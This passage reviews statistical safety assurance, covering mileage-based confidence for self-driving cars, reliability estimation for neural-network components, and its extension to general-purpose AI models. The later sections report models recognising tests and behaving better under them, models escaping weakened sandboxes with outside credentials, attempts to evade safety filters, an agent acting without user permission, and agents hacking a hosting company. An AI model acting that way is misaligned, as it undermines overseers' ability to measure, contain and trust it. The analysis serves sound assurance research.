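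| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Miles without a death for 95% confidence in the human rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 70% | 194 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

CBI requires fewer miles than the classical calculation if the prior confidence is above about 49%, and more if it is lower. For CBI to require fewer miles, the claimed limit also has to be well above the goal, ε. With 90% prior confidence, it has to be at least about a third higher. If the limit is below ε, no amount of driving can support the claim.

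The reduction from 275 million miles to 69 million comes from the prior. A vehicle no safer than a human driver has a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, so the test is not very demanding. Passing it only raises the assessor's confidence that the vehicle is safe enough from 90% to 95%. Driving 20 million miles without a death would raise it to just under 92%.

So the assessor needs a good reason to start at 90%. Zhao and his co-authors suggested relying on a safety subsystem with a simple task, such as bringing the vehicle to a stop, which engineers could build without machine learning and verify by conventional methods. Simulation results and experience with similar systems could add support. They acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had found a way to justify priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from these vehicles.

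A simple subsystem also has to recognise when to act. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, point out that road hazards may be hard to detect and resolve. Testers also cannot measure a monitor's effectiveness on one vehicle and assume it will be the same on another, because each vehicle makes different mistakes.

The method works better for less demanding uses. Suppose an inspection vehicle in a restricted area must fail less than once in 1,000 miles, and the assessor is 90% confident that it fails at most once in 10,000 miles. The vehicle needs about 830 failure-free miles to support the claim, while the classical method requires about 3,000. A company could drive either distance, and a failure would probably do less harm than on a public road.

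### What one death does to the claim

Earlier versions of CBI had mostly dealt with records containing no failures. Zhao and colleagues extended it because crashes and deaths involving automated vehicles had already occurred. If k deaths occur in n miles, the probability of that record at fatality rate x is proportional to

xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The worst prior still puts all its probability at two rates. The assessor's confidence that the company has met its goal goes on the rate up to ε that makes the record least likely, and the remaining probability goes on the rate above p that makes the record most likely.

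By this formula, a single death raises the requirement for the assessor with 90% prior confidence from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. With the classical method, it rises only from 275 million to about 435 million. CBI is therefore more favourable to the company than the classical method if nobody dies, and much less favourable after one death.

The increase is so large because the assessor allowed for rates as low as 10⁻¹⁵, which make a death look like strong evidence that the company missed its goal. If the assessor were certain that the rate could not be below 10⁻¹², the requirement would be about 920 million miles. If the assessor were certain that the vehicle could be no better than the company's goal, it would be about 500 million. An assessor could easily choose this lower limit without much thought. It hardly affects the required mileage when there have been no deaths, but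 changes it threefold after one.

In a longer example, 43 people have died and the claim is a fatality rate at least 20% lower than that of human drivers. Zhao and colleagues calculate that CBI then requires about 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion with a uniform prior. They defend the difference on grounds of public safety. But 43 deaths are enough to estimate a fatality rate fairly well, so the prior should matter less. The extra 72 billion miles come mainly from the possibility of a vehicle so safe that 43 deaths would be practically impossible. An assessor with such a record should state more about the rates in between.

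These calculations also assume that the vehicle does not change. After a death, the company would more likely change the software than blame bad luck and ask to continue testing the same vehicle. Even if the old version has driven 69 million miles and there is 99% confidence that the new one is no worse, Zhao and colleagues require another 19 million miles. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which the operating area changes, and 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old area replace only about 120 in the new one.

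### Why fewer disengagements do not prove safety

Developers have much more data on disengagements, in which a human test driver takes over from the vehicle. In a 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues analysed 51 months of Waymo's public reports, which contained 528 disengagements. They fitted eight reliability growth models to predict the distance to the next disengagement.

The reports gave only monthly totals, so the researchers placed the events at random within each month and repeated the analysis to check that the placement made little difference. The models' predictions differed at first, and most models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. After the researchers corrected each model for its past errors, the predictions were closer together. The best estimate was that the vehicles had an even chance of driving another 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement.

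Such predictions can help a company plan its testing, but they provide little evidence about deaths, which human drivers cause only about once in 92 million miles. Some disengagements prevent accidents, while others happen because a cautious driver is uncomfortable with a manoeuvre. Drivers also miss some dangerous situations that happen to end well. As the vehicle improves, they may trust it more and pay less attention, so disengagements could fall partly because supervision is weaker. If regulators treated the disengagement rate as a measure of safety, companies would have a reason to discourage drivers from taking over.

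Growth models also cannot detect a bad software update until something goes wrong. Zhao and colleagues think the models' predictions might eventually help justify a prior for CBI. That would require separating the hazardous disengagements from the rest and showing that the models are reliable at very high confidence levels, which researchers have rarely tested.

### Expanding a fleet as the evidence grows

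A company cannot demonstrate a low fatality rate before release, but it can start with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping". They calculate how much further a fleet can operate while keeping the chance of a mishap below a chosen limit, and call that amount of operation the confidence horizon. The assessor chooses what counts as a mishap, such as a fatal accident or a less serious one.

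The calculation uses Strigini and Povyakalo's worst-case bound, which starts from F, the prior probability that the system is fault-free. The next table gives the F needed for different horizons:

| Future operation compared with past | F for 90% confidence of no mishap | F for 95% | F for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth as much | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| The same amount | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times as much | 84% | 92% | 98% |
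| 100 times as much | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A modest prior is enough only for short steps.

Bishop and colleagues use an approximation for the first tests, because nobody would claim that a car sold to the public is probably fault-free. In their example, the assessor is 80% confident that the accident rate is no higher than one in 100 million kilometres. At that rate, the chance of an accident over a million kilometres is at most 1%, so at first the assessor can treat the 80% as if it were F. If 90% confidence is required, the fleet may then operate for three times as long as it already has.

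Each vehicle covers 10,000 kilometres a month. The company runs one vehicle in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If nothing goes wrong, by the end of that month it has 13 vehicle-months of experience and can operate for another 39, which would take nine vehicles 4.3 months.

The worst-case chance of an accident is highest in the first month, at about 20%, because there is no record yet. This figure equals the assessor's initial doubt that the vehicle meets the target. At each later step the chance is at most 10%. These risks do not simply add up, since a vehicle bad enough to cause the worst case in the first month would probably have an accident before the third. Over the first 100 vehicle-months, the total worst-case risk is about 21%, which is the initial doubt plus the small chance of an accident in a vehicle that does meet the target.

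This is still a weak guarantee if the mishap is a fatal accident. The fleet would cover about 242,000 miles in 39 vehicle-months, and human drivers would have roughly a 0.26% chance of causing a death over that distance. The permitted 10% is nearly 40 times as high. The real risk could be much lower, especially with an alert test driver, but the calculation does not show that the vehicle is as safe as a human driver. It limits the harm the company might do while finding out, and other road users bear part of that risk without having agreed to it.

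Growing fleets use up the confidence horizon faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of the time since production began. A fleet that may operate for k times its past amount then has a horizon in calendar time of

(√(k + 1) − 1) × time since production began

With k = 5, a year without a mishap supports about another year and a half. If production suddenly increases, the horizon shrinks. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, five industrial vehicles run for two years, and then the factory starts to add ten a month. With F at 92% and a required confidence of 95%, the horizon would be ten years if the fleet stayed at five vehicles, but it falls to about ten months when production starts. If the factory adds only three a month during the first year of production, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

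Bishop and colleagues expect the method to suit vehicles such as self-driving cranes and mining trucks, which do limited work in protected environments. They think it applies to consumer cars only in much more restricted cases, because road conditions vary, software changes often, and a large fleet soon exceeds the distance for which the approximation holds.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) summarises the argument that gradual deployment is inevitable because any safety claim made before deployment has a non-negligible chance of being wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* develops this point, using the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly an assessment can fail. A company that starts with 80% confidence therefore needs to consider how often assessments like its own have been wrong.

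### How a safety case uses the mileage

The main standards for automated vehicles cover different parts of the evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes ISO 26262 as a standard for hazards caused by malfunctions. It requires more rigorous development where a failure would be more harmful, more likely to matter or harder for people to control. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a sensor works as designed but cannot detect its surroundings well enough. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI components.

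ANSI/UL 4600 provides a structure for the whole safety case. According to Bishop and colleagues, developers who follow it keep updating the case with results from operation. Accident counts are "lagging indicators", because they measure harm that has already happened. Near misses, disengagements and characteristics of the development process are "leading indicators", which may give an earlier warning, although how well they predict accidents still has to be shown.

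*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes the CBI calculation directly. The developer states a prior confidence that the failure rate is below some value and a lower limit on the rate, then combines these with the test mileage to obtain confidence in the final claim. According to the templates, this could make the required testing feasible if the prior confidence is already fairly high. Compliance with the standards can help support that prior, but it does not determine its value.

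The mileage record also needs more detail than a count of failures. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that checks each manoeuvre the vehicle proposes and allows it or intervenes. In their example, the monitor makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions: two unnecessary interventions and two failures to intervene. A log that records only "four failures" would look the same if the monitor had missed four real hazards. Salako and Muhammad find that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it conservatively.

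It can be difficult to record whether the monitor prevented a crash. If it makes the vehicle brake and nobody is hurt, the braking may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, including how other road users would have reacted. The same problem affects miles driven with a human supervisor, because an intervention may hide the failure that the assessor wants to count. The reconstruction depends on a simulation that may be wrong, and Salako and Muhammad do not include that uncertainty in their calculations.

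## What can process evidence establish about a learned component?

Automated vehicles depend on learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of a written design. To build a pedestrian detector, for example, people mark the pedestrians in a large set of camera images, and a training program adjusts the parameters of a neural network until its output mostly agrees with the marks. If nobody retrains the network afterwards, it has a fixed task and a probability of failure on demand (pfd), like any other program. But the assessor lacks most of the evidence that would normally support a claim of low pfd.

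### Why the usual evidence is missing

Reviewers of conventional software compare the design and code with a specification, but nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. The training data have to take the specification's place, and *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) calls such data at best an incomplete description of the problem.

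Reviewers also have little to read. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used a network with about 15 million parameters just to sort small photographs into ten classes. Reviewers can check the code that runs such a network, but that code is the same whatever the network has learned. Coverage testing also loses most of its value, because a single image may exercise nearly all of that code.

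Developers also usually cannot believe that a learned component is fault-free, because they have counted its mistakes on images kept back from training. The network that sorted photographs got 8.5% of them wrong, so it is not fault-free.

Zhao and his co-authors looked for a substitute. They split a network's error rate into three parts:

error rate = Bayes error + approximation error + estimation error

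The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. It is above zero if the right answer is uncertain, for instance when two people label the same blurred shape differently. The approximation error is the gap between the Bayes error and the error rate of the best network with the chosen architecture. The estimation error is the gap between that network's error rate and the error rate of the network that training produced. Zhao and colleagues regard development as an attempt to reduce the approximation and estimation errors to zero, much as conventional developers try to remove every fault. An assessor could then assign a probability to the network having reached the Bayes error.

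Confidence in a bound on the failure rate supports a much weaker reliability claim than the same confidence in fault-freeness. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a detector misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000. The table gives the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand under conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). In the last two columns, the 90% includes a 50% probability that the detector meets a stricter bound.

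| Clean demands | Nothing else stated | 50% chance of an irreducible rate of 1 in 100,000 | 50% chance of being fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00028 | 0.00027 |
| 100,000 | 0.00100 | 0.000012 | 0.0000023 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00100 | 0.000010 | 0.0000002 |

If the assessor states nothing else, the figure again stops at the bound they already believed. The figures in the middle column also cannot fall below the irreducible rate, and someone has to justify both that rate and the 50%. A million failure-free demands would be suspicious in that case, because a detector with an error rate of one in 100,000 has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing them.

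The 50% is also hard to justify. Zhao and his colleagues point to research on training methods that find the best possible network, but the network that best fits the training images may do badly on new ones. One of Dong's networks misclassified 0.13% of its training images but 16.3% of its test images.

Missing a pedestrian in one image need not be a failure of the vehicle. If someone is in view for ten images, one detection may be enough. An assessor can therefore count each encounter, rather than each image, as a demand, which gives a lower probability of failure on demand (pfd). But multiplying the miss rates for the ten images would be a mistake, because a dark coat or an unusual posture can cause a miss in all of them.

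### What takes its place

Developers can show that their images cover a list of conditions, such as darkness, rain, children and wheelchairs. This guards against obvious gaps only in the listed conditions, and it doesn't establish a failure rate. Testing on a balanced dataset can also give the wrong rate. Suppose a detector misses 3% of pedestrians at night and 0.5% by day. On test images split evenly between night and day, it misses 1.75%. If only a tenth of real encounters happen at night, it misses 0.75% in operation. Developers can correct for the difference if they know the operational profile, but Dong and colleagues note that developers often collect balanced data because they don't know the profile.

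Training controls such as checks on the labels, records of every version, and strict separation of training and test images give an assessor good reason to trust the test score. It is much harder to say how far they lower the pfd. Zhao's framework links data collection to the Bayes error, the choice of architecture to the approximation error, and training to the estimation error. Zhao and colleagues say that calculating how much each stage reduces its error remains an open challenge. They expect that assessors will have to rely on expert judgement and on records of similar networks.

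Robustness verification comes closer to a proof. For a given image, an analyst shows mathematically that no change smaller than a certain size, such as slightly brightening some pixels, will alter the network's answer. The result holds for every input in a small region around that image, but it does not show that the answer is right. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* that a classifier that answers "dog" to everything is perfectly robust.

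In out-of-distribution detection, a second piece of software compares each input with the training data while the component is in use, and raises an alarm if the input looks unfamiliar. This gives no assurance about errors on familiar inputs. For unfamiliar ones, the assessor needs to know how often they occur and what fraction the software misses. If one image in 100 is unfamiliar and the software flags 95% of those, one image in 2,000 is unfamiliar and goes unflagged. But developers can measure the 95% only on unfamiliar images they thought to collect, and the dangerous ones may be of a kind nobody considered.

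Some researchers have tried to combine these kinds of evidence in one calculation. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) builds a Bayesian network from the quality of the data, the adequacy of the testing and the component's own uncertainty. That uncertainty is measured as the spread of the component's answers when it processes the same input several times with different parts switched off. But nobody has the probabilities that a Bayesian network needs for its connections, such as how much good data coverage lowers the chance of an error.

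### Turning robustness into a failure probability

In 2020, Zhao and his co-authors gave a simple example of how robustness verification could supply a prior for CBI. In the example, every possible input is a point on a line, and all points are equally likely. An analyst verifies a short stretch around each training example. If the stretches cover 99.9% of the line and the network gives the correct answer for every example, it can fail on at most one input in 1,000. But the verification tool may contain errors, and a point near a training example may have a different correct answer. An assessor who has 10% doubt about such assumptions could then be 90% confident that the pfd is at most 0.001.

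Images have far more dimensions than a line. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Suppose an analyst verified a box around each of the 60,000 training images, allowing every pixel to vary by a tenth of the brightness range in either direction. Together the boxes would fill less than 10⁻⁵⁴³ of the input space. Real digits occupy only a tiny part of that space, so this fraction is not the chance that a new digit falls inside a box. Estimating that chance requires a statistical test, in which new digits are collected and those that fall inside a box are counted.

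The method that Dong and colleagues developed does not need every region to be free of errors. They divide the input space into cells and estimate how often the network fails in each one:

pfd = Σ wᵢ × λᵢ

Here wᵢ is the probability that a demand falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the fraction of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong. If 0.01% of demands fall in a cell where the network is wrong 20% of the time, that cell adds 0.00002 to the pfd.

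Their main example is a network that assigns points on a square to one of two classes, as if they were red and green traffic lights. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the two closest points that have different labels, and make the cells slightly smaller than the distance between them, so that each cell should have only one correct answer. The distance is 0.004013, and a side of 0.004 gives 62,500 cells.
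2. Estimate the operational profile by placing a small smooth bump on every data point and adding the bumps together. The height of the sum at the centre of a cell gives its weight.
3. Draw random points in each cell and count the network's mistakes. If the cell contains a labelled data point, that label is the correct answer. If the cell is empty, the network's own most common answer counts as correct. A cell that contains both labels counts as always failing.
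4. Multiply each cell's failure fraction by its weight and add up the results.

The same researchers also tried the method on two more sets of points and on two collections of images, MNIST and CIFAR10, which contains small photographs. The image results are from the 2021 version:

| Data | Errors on test data | Average over cells, equally weighted | Average weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
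| Points, main example | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.0% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

In the main example, most of the mistakes are near the middle of the square, where demands are also most common, so weighting by the profile raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49%.

The estimates for the point data are lower than the error rates on the test data, by a factor of almost ten for the sparse set, which is worrying. If the test points come from the operational profile, as the method assumes its data do, their error rate is already a fair estimate of the pfd. Dong and his colleagues attribute the difference to the robustness of these networks. The treatment of empty cells is probably another cause. If the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the method treats its wrong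 answer as correct and gives the cell a perfect score. Sparse data leave more cells empty, and the gap is widest for the sparse set.

Dong and colleagues accept that the rule for empty cells is a strong assumption if the network does worse than guessing in some regions. A safety assessor would worry most about those regions.

For the main example, the upper limit at 97.5% confidence is 0.004899, barely above the estimate of 0.004891. That agrees with the formula only if the figure the paper labels as the variance is actually the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the limit is about 0.0088. Neither limit accounts for uncertainty about the assumptions.

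### What happens with larger inputs

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. At 0.04 seconds per cell, the square takes about 42 minutes. With cells of the same size, the calculation would take a week if each input had a third value, and five years if it had a fourth. For MNIST, dividing each pixel's brightness range in half would produce about 10²³⁶ cells. The simulated underwater vehicle in Dong's case study uses images with 196,608 values.

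The researchers therefore train another network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers and estimate the profile from those. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues then examined only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR10. At the speeds they report, the computing takes about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR10. They still had to test robustness on the full images, by randomly changing the pixels. A camera may never produce most of the altered images, so the 23% failure rate on CIFAR10 is hard to interpret for real photographs.

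The later version takes a random sample of regions around existing images and averages their failure fractions, weighting each by the estimated profile. This seems to count the profile twice, since common kinds of image already appear more often in the sample. Suppose 90% of images are from daytime and the rest are from night, and the two kinds occupy equally large parts of the compressed space. Daytime regions then appear nine times as often in the sample and each carries nine times the weight, so night accounts for only about 1% of the result instead of 10%. The weights would be right for a balanced dataset, but a balanced dataset can't be used to estimate the profile.

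Regions around existing images also leave out anything that nobody has photographed. The method covers only classification. Dong and his colleagues do not address whether a detector finds an object in the right place, recognises it in time and keeps track of it, all of which matter when the object is a pedestrian.

Their experiments do give a reason not to rely on robustness scores alone. In adversarial training, developers alter the training images to provoke mistakes and train the network on the altered versions. On CIFAR10, this raised the error rate on ordinary test images from 8.5% to 16.3%, yet the estimated pfd improved. For a small ground robot that reads traffic signs, the average detection score fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and the score for one-way signs from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues concluded that the training may have made the robot's detector less reliable, so an assessor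 who looked only at robustness might have preferred the worse detector.

For error rates as high as those in the table, ordinary testing is simpler. MNIST has 10,000 test images, enough to estimate an error rate of 2.4% to within about 0.3 percentage points at 95% confidence, provided the images represent real use. The cell method would be more valuable for much lower failure rates, which take many more test cases to estimate, but nobody has shown that it is accurate at those rates.

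### What guidance accepts

Dong and his colleagues wrote that existing safety standards could not be applied to systems with learned components and that there was no commonly accepted way to certify such systems. More guidance is now available, but it largely follows the pattern of the older standards. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, with a template for the safety argument at each stage. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a safety argument for the AI components of road vehicles, with evidence from across their development.

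The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which calls its own set of activities "learning assurance", comes closest to asking for the missing link. It wants developers to provide statistical limits on how much worse a component may perform on new data than on its training data. Zhao and colleagues also mention such limits as a possible source of priors. The limits normally rest on the assumption that the training data and future demands come from the same distribution, so they too depend on the operational profile.

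### Does the evidence predict failures in use?

Hardly any published research seems to record such evidence before release and then compare it with failures in service. Studies of "operational" testing often don't measure failures in service. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which examines models that work with computer code, the operational data are a part of the original dataset kept back from training. The researchers measure how well 200 selected tests estimate accuracy on the rest. This helps save labelling work, but it doesn't show whether the dataset resembles real use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes the general point that a public dataset is only a proxy until somebody establishes how it relates to the intended use.

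Deployment can also change the component's behaviour even when the inputs stay the same. According to *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026), earlier studies found that the same deep-learning program can behave differently on different platforms. A test record from the developer's computers may therefore not show how the detector behaves in the vehicle, even if the parameters are identical.

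A convincing study would need many comparable components with known failure rates in service. Zhao and his co-authors suggest a repository of networks built in similar ways. Conventional software has the same problem, since ten successful products are weak evidence that the eleventh will succeed. With learned components, though, a developer can train the same network many times with small changes to the process and measure how the error rate responds. Such experiments could show how much a particular practice helps at error rates of around 1%, but not at one in a million.

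### Whether to assure the component at all

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) doubt that assessors should rely on the learned component itself for strong evidence. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, they argue that claims needing very high confidence require a thorough understanding of how critical components work inside, as well as testing. They consider this understanding infeasible for machine learning. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, also from 2024, they apply the argument to vehicles, which choose their actions using a model of their surroundings. They argue that nobody can assure the model's accuracy if learned perception builds it.

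*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, a 2025 position paper, objects to a shift in attention from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" and argues that engineers should start from the whole system. A simple monitor that limits what the learned component can do fits this approach well.

Zhao and colleagues agree that no single kind of evidence is enough, and they present their framework as a supplement to existing ones. Assessors also need to keep studying the component because, even with a good monitor, they need some figure for how often the component fails. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) takes the middle position that assessors can measure a component's properties, such as accuracy, and state their uncertainty about them, but that safety is largely meaningful only for a system.

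Much of the disagreement depends on the level of reliability claimed. Suppose a factory vehicle has a reliable conventional scanner, so its learned detector only has to notice 99 people in 100. About 460 representative encounters without a miss would support that claim at 99% confidence. Process evidence would then only have to show that the developers kept the test images out of training and that the vehicle runs the network they tested, which it can do well. If the detector had to miss no more than one person in a million, the test would take 4.6 million encounters. Process evidence would have to replace most of those encounters, so the assessor would need to know how much each practice lowers the failure rate.

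## Does the method carry over to general-purpose AI models?

A pedestrian detector has one task, so testers can at least say what counts as a failure. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, will attempt almost anything a user can describe. To calculate a failure probability, an assessor needs a definition of failure, countable demands, a stable operational profile, an oracle, and a version that stays in service long enough to build a record. Whether these exist depends largely on what people use the model for.

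### Answering questions in a pharmacy

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses a general-purpose model only to answer customers' questions about their medicines. A failure is an answer that could lead someone to take a harmful dose or combination. Each conversation is one demand, and it starts from the same state if the model keeps no memory of earlier customers. The chain knows what its customers ask, so testers can draw questions in realistic proportions, although the mix will change in flu season or when a new drug comes out. A pharmacist with a reference book can act as the oracle. Checking 4,603 answers at three minutes each takes about 230 hours.

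One part of the calculation changes. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question well on Monday and badly on Tuesday. Write f(x) for the chance that it fails on question x. Then

pfd = Σ Q(x) × f(x), for all questions x

The zero-failure rule still works, because it depends only on the chance of failure on a randomly drawn demand. The chain could therefore test a claim that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is harmful.

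But at 1,000 questions a day, a system that only just met this target would average one harmful answer a day. To support a claim of one in a million at 99% confidence, the chain would need 4.6 million harmless answers, which would take more than 12 years. New versions arrive much faster than that. Anthropic announced version 5 of its Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models on 9 June (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Version 5.1 followed twelve weeks later, on 1 September, and version 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Twelve weeks of questions without a harmful answer would support a claim of about one in 18,000 at the same confidence.

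The chain could stay with an old version for as long as the supplier offers it. If it upgrades, it needs grounds for believing that the new version is no worse, and that belief can be wrong. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment (how well a model does what people want). The predecessor was less than a month old.

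The chain also has to know which model is answering. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), safety filters on Fable 5.2 block most biology research requests, and Opus 5, a different model, answers them. In early testing, the filters blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than those in version 5.1. If any pharmacy questions trigger the filters, adjusting the filters changes the system even if both models stay the same.

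### An agent with tools

Suppose a company gives the same model a web browser, the ability to run code and access to the company's accounts, and asks it to complete projects that take days. A model that acts this way is called an agent.

Failure is much harder to define for a general-purpose AI model. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, would go ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Whether such an action is a failure depends on what the user would have allowed, which the user may never have said. Developers also worry about much worse outcomes, such as a model helping someone develop a new biological weapon, and they change how they define these outcomes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for weapons development and the automation of AI research.

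The failure rate can depend heavily on what counts as one demand. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with Claude Opus 5, reports on monitoring of the model's use inside the company. Fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions contained attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may need hundreds to finish a task. If 0.01% of completions contained such an attempt and the attempts were spread evenly, a task of 500 completions would have nearly a 5% chance of containing one. If the attempts were concentrated in a few tasks, the share of tasks affected would be much smaller.

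The operational profile is hardly stable either. The agent's own actions partly determine what it encounters next. Users are likely to give a more capable version harder jobs, so the demands change with the model. Attackers who plant hostile instructions on web pages choose ones that work, so the past frequency of such instructions is a poor guide to their future frequency.

The oracle has to judge long sequences of actions, often without a known right answer. OpenAI relies partly on automated monitors that look for misbehaviour in a model's actions and written reasoning. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that omits it. The monitor's detection rate therefore depends on the model, so an assessor cannot assume that the rate will stay the same for the next version.

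### When a model can recognise a test

Conventional software handles a test demand the same way as an identical real one, unless somebody deliberately wrote it not to. A language model may detect signs that a situation is artificial and behave better because of them, even though nobody intended this. Researchers call this recognition of tests "evaluation awareness". In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the measured rate of evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

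The problem persists. Help Net Security reports that, among recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were the most likely to say they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.

In the simplest case, this has the same effect as an oracle that misses failures at random. If a model never fails on the fraction a of tests that it recognises, and fails on the others as often as in real use, testers need about 1/(1 − a) times as many tests to support the same claim. The 4,603 tests become about 5,800 if a is 20.6%, and about 460,000 if a is 99%.

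The first of these figures is probably too reassuring. Measured awareness may miss suspicion that the model never expresses. The calculation also assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise any test, but a scenario that gives it a chance to deceive someone is probably easier to recognise as a test than a question about cough syrup. If the model recognises every such scenario as a test, no number of clean results will show what it does when the chance to deceive is real.

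The pharmacy can largely avoid the problem by testing with questions copied from real conversations. People testing an agent often have to invent situations, because they cannot let it do real damage. They need to know how much the agent's behaviour differs between tests and real use. A model that suspected it was being tested as often in real use as in tests might behave equally well in both.

Researchers can also alter a model's internal representations. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, deceptive behaviour increased more sharply than in any previous generation. This suggests that the model's ordinary test results were too favourable, although the intervention may have had other effects.

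Evaluation awareness also makes it hard to interpret improvements. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the model. Most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. Help Net Security gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
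| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The improvement may well be real, but the model with the best result is also one of the two that most often expressed suspicion, so these figures cannot distinguish better behaviour from better recognition of tests. The 3.1% is also not a pfd, because few real tasks require an escape.

### How well the evidence predicted events in 2026

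When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, it assessed the overall risk from misalignment as very low. On 1 September, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm to low in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating stayed at low three weeks later in the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, and in November for Mythos 5.2.

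The new incidents do not contradict the earlier figure of 0.01%, because that figure came from employees' use of the model, not from hacking exercises. A good record in one setting is weak evidence about the other.

OpenAI's experience was similar. In July its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later said the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The company's tests found GPT-6.1 Astra's problems before release, so they had some predictive value. But showing that a model will almost never fail is harder than finding problems in a bad one.

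### What developers put in their safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still described the debate about such safety cases as being at an early stage.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

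The guidelines call mostly for process evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes manual reviews of training data, penalties for models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, and repeated attempts to break the sandbox. Developers should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, each with the power to veto the training run.

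Live monitoring and incident investigations provide an operating record, but only for training, because the guidelines do not cover deployment. These accounts describe practices and stopping rules but give no estimate of the probability that a model will cause harm.

A training record may also come from a different system than the one being assessed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones. That evidence helps only if a larger run produces similar behaviour. Anthropic's August report lists possible sudden changes with scale among its limitations.

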